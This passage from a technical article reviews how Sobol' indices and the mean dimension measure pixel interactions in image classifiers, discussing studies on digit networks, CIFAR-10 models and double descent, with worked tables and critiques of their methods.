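| What varies | The image and one pixel's value | The visibility of each region |
| Source of the new value | Another image | A blend with a fixed baseline |
| Are the features independent? | Usually not | Yes, by design |
| What the map describes | A whole collection | One image |

A swap map shows how much the classifier's output depends on the value at each position across the collection, while a mask map shows how much it depends on each part of a single image being visible. A mask map of an aeroplane photograph might show that the wing matters and the sky doesn't, but a swap map averages over photographs that have a wing, sky or fur at the same position.

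With a black baseline, black regions always score zero, as in other methods that use a black reference. Independent masks still require the classifier to extrapolate, because an image with 121 separately dimmed squares doesn't look like any photograph.

The distribution of the masks also affects the results. When Fel and colleagues applied the method to film reviews, their default masks removed half the words on average, often including the ones that decided the verdict. For the language model BERT, removing one word at a time gave a deletion score of 0.531, better than the 0.662 for the total indices (lower is better). Masks that removed far fewer words reduced the score for the total indices to 0.527.

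Fel later became less optimistic about heat maps in general. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the mask method, reports that such maps did little to help real users understand models in complex cases, although they were sufficient for spotting biases in simpler ones. A possible explanation in the thesis is that a map shows where a model finds its evidence but not what it detects there.

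### Brightness, rotation and other transformations

The features can also be changes to the whole image. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, took one photograph of a weld and varied its brightness, rotation and tilt at random. They ran 1,000 versions through a network trained to recognise welding defects and recorded its output for each.

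Polynomial chaos fits a polynomial to the results instead of swapping values. The polynomial's terms are orthogonal, so each term's squared coefficient, multiplied by a known constant, is its contribution to the variance. Adding the contributions of all terms that involve the same inputs gives the variance components. With three inputs and terms up to the fourth degree, there are only 35 coefficients to estimate, but the 784 pixels of a digit image would require 308,505 even with terms only up to the second degree.

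The components for the weld photograph, as shares of the variance, were:

| Component | Share |
|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 0.370 |
| Brightness alone | 0.171 |
| Rotation alone | 0.110 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| All three | 0.061 |

The total indices are therefore 0.69 for tilt, 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. In the paper's text, brightness and rotation each have an influence of 0.03, but in its table that number is their interaction.

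Bahr and colleagues also tested a network that checks the emblems on BMW cars. They physically changed the lighting and the angle of the emblem and took 100 new photographs. The interaction between brightness and rotation was the largest component, at 0.403, but the polynomial fitted less well, with a relative error of 0.23 compared with 0.057 for the weld. In both experiments, the indices depend on the chosen ranges. The brightness factor for the weld ran from 0, a black image, to 2, and a narrower range would probably have made brightness look less important. They also note that results for one fixed image may not hold for others.

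Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, applied transformations such as blurring, erasing a rectangle and removing colour to many images. They calculated indices for individual units in AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which gave a separate map for each unit and transformation. Some deep units still responded strongly to a local blur or to the loss of colour. When the researchers shifted the image and wrapped the pixels around to the opposite edge, the first-order maps showed bars along the border. These bars fit the evidence that networks treat image borders differently, although the shift also leaves a seam where the old edges meet.

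Kharyuk and colleagues designed their transformations to be independent, but then added random switches to turn each one on or off. This made a transformation's settings depend on its switch. They considered Sobol' indices unreliable for dependent inputs, so they turned to Shapley values. But the dependence exists only within each transformation. If we treat a switch and its settings as a single feature, the features are independent again, and Jansen's identity holds for each one.

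## Adding up the indices to measure interactions between pixels

A heat map shows how much the output depends on each pixel, but not whether the pixels act separately or in combination. Adding up the total indices gives the mean dimension, a single number that measures how much the pixels interact.

### The mean dimension

The functional ANOVA splits the variance of the output into components, one for each group of features. The mean dimension is the average number of features in a group, with each group weighted by its share of the variance:

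mean dimension = Σ_u |u| σ_u² / σ².

Here u runs over all the groups, |u| is the number of features in the group, and σ_u² is its variance component. In the earlier example, g = x_1 + x_1x_2, half the variance comes from x_1 alone and half from the interaction of x_1 and x_2. The mean dimension is therefore (1 × 1 + 2 × 1)/2 = 1.5.

The mean dimension equals the sum of the normalised total indices, because this sum counts each variance component once for each of its features. For a 784-pixel digit image, we therefore need only one total index per pixel, rather than the variance component of every group of pixels.

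If the features are independent, the components add up to the variance, so the mean dimension is a weighted average of group sizes and lies between 1 and the number of features. It is 1 if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, and it equals the number of features only if all the variance comes from an interaction among all of them.

Like other ANOVA quantities, the mean dimension depends on the distribution of the features. If x_2 is +1 in 90% of images instead of 50%, the mean dimension of the same function falls from 1.5 to 1.1.

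Hahn and colleagues trace the measure to a 1997 paper by Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen on valuing mortgage-backed securities. Valuing these securities requires averaging a function of many variables, which some numerical methods do very accurately when most of the variance comes from small groups of variables. *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2019) mentions an alternative measure, the effective dimension, which is often the group size at the 99th percentile of the variance. It can be much larger than the mean group size and is harder to calculate.

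### The digit network before and after softmax

Hoyt and Owen estimated the mean dimension of all ten logits and all ten probabilities of their digit classifier under each of their 13 distributions of independent pixels. They used winding stairs with one or two million finite changes per pixel.

The 130 estimates for the logits all lie between 1.35 and 1.92. Those for the probabilities are much higher, with 123 of the 130 between 3 and 20. The difference must come from softmax, since the logits and probabilities share every earlier step of the network.

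Hoyt and Owen explain that softmax starts by exponentiating the logits, which turns sums into products. In a product, the effect of changing one factor depends on all the others. They give the mean dimension of a product of independent factors, which we can write as

Σ_j q_j / (1 − Π_j (1 − q_j)),

where q_j is the variance of factor j divided by its average square. To see how large the effect can be, suppose that a logit is a sum of 784 independent, normally distributed contributions with equal variances. Its mean dimension is 1. After exponentiation, the mean dimension depends on how much the logit varies:

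| Standard deviation of the logit | Mean dimension of its exponential |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 15.8 |

Softmax then divides by the sum of the exponentials, which keeps the probability below 1, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show that even a logit without interactions could produce a probability with a mean dimension in the range that Hoyt and Owen found.

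The probability of a digit usually has a lower mean dimension when the pixel values come from images of that digit. For the probability of a zero, the mean dimension is 3.52 with pixels from zeros and between 7.42 and 36.12 with pixels from any other digit. This is probably because the network rarely gives a high probability of a zero to speckled images made from other digits. When most of the variance comes from a few unusual images, several pixels typically have to take the right values together, which counts as a large interaction.

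Two of the estimates, both for the probability of the digit 1, are above the maximum of 784. They are the 4,109 mentioned earlier, for random greys, and 936, for pixels that were black or white at random. Hoyt and Owen attribute them to the tiny variance of this probability on such images. If a few rare images produce most of that variance, some of them may contribute to the finite changes but be missing from the sample used to estimate the variance, which can make the normalised sum far too large. The logit for the digit 1 does not have this problem, and its estimates are 1.76 and 1.62 on the same two distributions.

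### Are pixels used one, two or three at a time?

Hoyt and Owen conclude from the low values for the logits that the network uses the pixels "mostly one or two or three at a time", and that interactions of 100 or more pixels cannot be meaningfully large.

As a statement about variance, this follows from the averages. Every group contains at least one pixel, and a group of four or more exceeds that minimum by at least three. If such groups have a share p of the variance, the mean dimension is at least 1 + 3p. The same reasoning gives limits for other group sizes:

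| Mean dimension | Smallest possible share of single pixels | Largest possible share of groups of 4 or more | Largest possible share of groups of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 65% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 1.92 | 8% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 6% |

For every logit, groups of one to three pixels therefore account for at least 69% of the variance. For a probability, a mean dimension of 7 doesn't guarantee that these groups account for any of the variance.

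A network can have a low mean dimension without processing pixels in small groups. Hoyt and Owen studied ridge functions, which depend on their inputs only through one or a few weighted sums. A single neuron is an example, since it applies a function such as ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs. They calculated that a ReLU applied to the equally weighted sum of 134 million independent normal inputs has a mean dimension of only 1.47, even though its output depends on all the inputs at once.

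To derive this value, we scale the weights so that the sum has a variance of 1. With so many inputs, replacing one changes the sum only slightly, and the output changes by that amount times the slope of the function. The indices of all the inputs therefore add up to the average squared slope, and dividing this by the variance of the output gives the mean dimension. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average square is 0.5. The variance of the output is 0.341, so the mean dimension is 0.5/0.341, or 1.47.

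The result depends mainly on the shape of the function. Here are approximate values for the sum of 784 independent normal inputs with equal weights:

| Output | Mean dimension |
|---|---|
| The sum itself | 1 |
| ReLU of the sum | 1.5 |
| ReLU of the sum minus 2, which is positive 2.3% of the time | 4 |
| 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise | 18 |

The last function jumps from 0 to 1, and Hoyt and Owen prove that the mean dimension of such functions can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. If we choose the predicted label as the output, a classifier that only adds up evidence from separate pixels could therefore still have a high mean dimension, because the label jumps from one class to another.

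An untrained network can also have a low mean dimension. Hahn and colleagues built a network with random weights and fed it 200 independent normal features. Its mean dimension was 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with tanh, a smoother function that is nearly linear for small inputs. The mean dimensions of the trained digit classifier's logits are in the same range.

The 13 distributions also provide weaker support than their number suggests. Hoyt and Owen find it reassuring that the distributions give similar results, but none produces the continuous strokes of real digits, which may involve interactions between dozens of pixels.

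### Replacing pixels with principal components

We could avoid speckled images by adding up the substitution indices from real images, but the sum is then no longer an average group size. Take the output x + z again, where both features have a variance of 1. It has no interactions, so its mean dimension should be 1:

| Correlation between x and z | Output variance | Sum of normalised substitution indices | Sum of normalised total indices |
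|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.9 |

Hahn and colleagues therefore describe images with features that are uncorrelated. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a set of patterns such that every image is a weighted sum of them and the weights, called scores, are uncorrelated across the collection. For two neighbouring pixels with equal variance, the patterns are their sum and their difference. The procedure, which Hahn describes in more detail, is as follows:

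1. Train the network on ordinary images.
2. Compute the principal components of the images and keep all 3,072 of them, so that no information is lost.
3. Add a layer at the front of the network that converts scores back into pixel values. This inverse PCA layer has nothing to learn, and the extended network gives the same output for an image's scores as the original network gives for its pixels.
4. Apply the usual swapping procedure to the scores instead of the pixel values, and add up the normalised indices.

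Swapping a principal component changes every pixel that it covers, so the result measures interactions between components, which can differ greatly from interactions between pixels. If the output is the product of two correlated normal pixels with mean 0 and equal variance, it is a pure interaction between the pixels. But the product also equals a quarter of the square of their sum minus a quarter of the square of their difference. The sum and difference are, up to scaling, the principal components, and they are independent. The output therefore has no interaction between components, and its mean dimension in terms of them is 1.

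Hahn accordingly writes that the procedure does not give the mean dimension for the original data, and recommends it only for comparing networks.

Even as a measure of interactions between patterns, the sum of the indices is imperfect, because uncorrelated features can still be dependent. Contrast is an obvious source of dependence in photographs. A low-contrast photograph has small scores for almost every pattern, while a high-contrast one has many large scores. Suppose there are only two scores, each ±1 in low-contrast images and ±3 in high-contrast ones, with random signs. The scores are uncorrelated, but we can infer the size of one from the size of the other. A swap can combine a score of size 1 with a score of size 3, which never happens in a real image. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not strictly independent.

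### Tests on known functions

When the inputs are independent, we can check the estimates against known values. In the earlier test on the Ishigami function, the estimate averaged 1.241, against a true value of 1.24. The excess over 1 comes from a single interaction between the first and third inputs, which accounts for 24% of the variance. Adding seven irrelevant inputs and retraining made little difference.

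For the simulator of nuclear waste disposal, they report a mean dimension of about 2.10. This should equal the sum of the normalised indices, but the indices in their table add up to 2.01. The discrepancy is small, but rounding can explain at most 0.06 of it.

### Values for colour photographs

Hahn and colleagues then applied the inverse PCA layer to networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the loss on the true class as the output. They ran one comparison of three architectures and another of five ResNets of different depths:

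| Comparison | Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures | LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.55% |
| Architectures | DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.58% |
| Architectures | ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.18% |
| Depths | ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.43% |
| Depths | ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.47% |
| Depths | ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 20.98% |
| Depths | ResNet-101 | 8.06 | 21.19% |
| Depths | ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.20% |

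The mean dimension rose during training and then levelled off, earlier for LeNet-5 than for the deeper networks. The paper concludes that the mean dimension increases with a network's complexity and number of layers, but stops rising beyond about 50 layers. The paper suggests that this plateau might indicate how complex a network needs to be for a given task.

The comparison of architectures doesn't support depth as the explanation for differences in mean dimension, since DenseNet-121 has more layers than ResNet-101 but a lower mean dimension. Among the ResNets, mean dimension changes substantially only between 34 and 50 layers, where the standard design also switches to a different building block. Among ResNets with the same type of block, the values differ by no more than 0.41.

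Small differences may also be noise. ResNet-101 appears in both comparisons with different mean dimensions and test errors, presumably because Hahn and colleagues trained it twice. LeNet-5 has a mean dimension of 2.97 here but 2.69 in their separate analysis of its layers. The rises and falls across ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are not much larger than these gaps.

The choice of output could also explain part of the pattern. The loss is close to zero for every image that a network classifies correctly and confidently, so a few misclassified images can produce most of its variance. As with the ReLU that is rarely positive, this can raise the mean dimension without any change in how the network combines its inputs. The mean dimension might therefore rise during training only because the network becomes more confident. Repeating the analysis on the logits would show how much of the increase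 remains.

These values also can't be compared with those for the digit classifier, which were computed for pixels instead of principal components, and from logits or probabilities instead of the loss.

### Values below 1

To find out where interactions arise, Hahn and colleagues treated every neuron of LeNet-5 as an output in its own right and averaged the mean dimensions within each layer:

| Layer, in order | Network with ReLU | Network with tanh |
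|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| ReLU or tanh | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| Max-pooling | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| Convolution | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| ReLU or tanh | 1.73 | 1.72 |
| Max-pooling | 3.22 | 2.09 |
| Linear | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| ReLU or tanh | 2.34 | 1.40 |
| Linear | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| Loss | 2.69 | 3.18 |

The average rises at every ReLU or tanh, which is plausible because these functions are nonlinear. But several values are below 1, which is impossible for independent features. Hahn and colleagues do not comment on this.

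Sampling error can push an estimate slightly below 1. Hoyt and Owen obtained about 0.998 for a function of a single input, whose mean dimension must be exactly 1. Sampling error probably also explains the 0.999 for the first convolution. That layer is linear, and the true sum for a linear output is exactly 1 whenever the features are uncorrelated.

Dependence between the scores is a more likely cause of the values around 0.8 and 0.9. If the output in the contrast example is the sum of the two squared scores, it is 2 for low-contrast images and 18 for high-contrast ones, so its variance is 64. Each score has a substitution index of 16, so the normalised indices add up to 32/64 = 0.5, although the output has no interactions and the scores are uncorrelated. The later layers of a network are nonlinear functions of the image, so contrast could lower their sums of indices in the same way. The sums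 may fall more with ReLU than with tanh, because tanh levels off for large inputs, which limits the effect of high contrast.

We cannot completely rule out sampling error. A few large changes could dominate the later layers, and averaging over neurons would not remove this error if all the neurons were tested on the same swaps. To tell the two causes apart, we can shuffle the scores among the images separately for each component. This makes the components' scores independent, so every true value must be at least 1. Values of 0.8 on the shuffled data would then point to sampling error.

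If dependence is the cause, it also affects the values for whole networks. It could lower some and raise others, so even the relative comparisons that Hahn recommends are uncertain.

### A peak where networks begin to fit their training data

In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) object that swapping values between images ignores the correlations within each image, and that the true conditional distribution of a pixel is unknown. They therefore measure the mean dimension on random images in which every pixel is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and call the result the Boolean mean dimension. The pixels are then independent and the calculation needs no photographs, but the result describes the network's response to noise.

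Researchers have used this measure of interactions to study double descent. When we train larger and larger networks on the same data, the test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak occurs at about the size where the network can first fit all its training examples.

For a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, they derived a formula for the Boolean mean dimension. When there is little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the mean dimension peaks at the same network size as the test error. They found a similar peak in experiments with handwritten digits, and with ResNet-18 networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-10. In most of these experiments, they gave some training images wrong labels to make the peaks clearer, but for the simplest networks the peak in mean dimension was easy to see even with correct labels.

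The Boolean mean dimension could help to detect overfitting without test data, but its peak doesn't always coincide with the peak in the test error. In the theoretical model, the best choice of regularisation removes the peak in the test error, while the Boolean mean dimension still rises and falls. A high value therefore doesn't prove that a network generalises badly.

Demyanenko and colleagues also measured how many randomly chosen pixels they had to flip before a network changed a correct answer. Networks with a higher Boolean mean dimension needed fewer flips. They describe this as robustness to adversarial attacks, but an attacker would choose the pixels deliberately.

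The peak was in the same place whether it was measured with black-and-white noise, two kinds of continuous noise, or training images with one pixel replaced by a random value. This is encouraging for comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that the values themselves are right for photographs.

Their results also show that larger, more complex networks do not always have a higher mean dimension or more interactions. Past the width at which the mean dimension peaked, making the networks wider lowered it. Hahn and colleagues varied the depth and the architecture, used a different output and swapped principal components, so the two sets of results need not conflict.

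### Vision transformers and other current models

No published study appears to have repeated these measurements on current image classifiers, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them through a step called attention. The networks in the studies above are small or date from before 2018.

Recent work on related questions uses other methods or other data. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model*, build a network out of ANOVA components, so its interactions are visible from the start. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes Sobol' indices for neural networks and applies them to a table of patients' health measurements as an example.

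*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) comes closer to the question for images. It examines how well vision transformers recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts. Restricting each patch of the DINOv2 model to information from its close neighbours weakened this ability, most of all in the middle layers, while blocking the close neighbours had little effect. This model therefore relies on interactions between distant parts of an image, but the experiment doesn't show how many patches interact at a time.

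*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers that process strings of bits are biased towards low sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a function is the average number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. For outputs of −1 and +1, dividing it by the variance of the output gives the Boolean mean dimension. However, the proof concerns a stricter property, that for long enough inputs a transformer always has some strings where no single flip changes the output. A function that returns the first bit has no such strings, although its mean dimension is 1, the lowest possible. Transformers should therefore be unable to learn it, but in the paper's experiments they learned it for inputs of practical length. Such results are weak evidence about the mean dimension of an image classifier.

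Measuring the mean dimension directly is difficult partly because it takes so many runs of the classifier. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so swapping each one 20,000 times would take about 3 billion runs. But we can estimate the mean dimension without an accurate index for every feature. We can choose a random feature for each swap, average half the squared changes in the output, and multiply by the number of features. With 20,000 swaps, this takes only 40,000 runs, although the estimate will be noisy if a few features account for most of the sum.

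Swapping whole patches may be more informative for a vision transformer. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches, so 20,000 swaps of each would take about 5 million runs. The patches of a photograph are still correlated, so the sum of their indices would not be a true mean dimension, but it could be compared with the sum for the same network before training.
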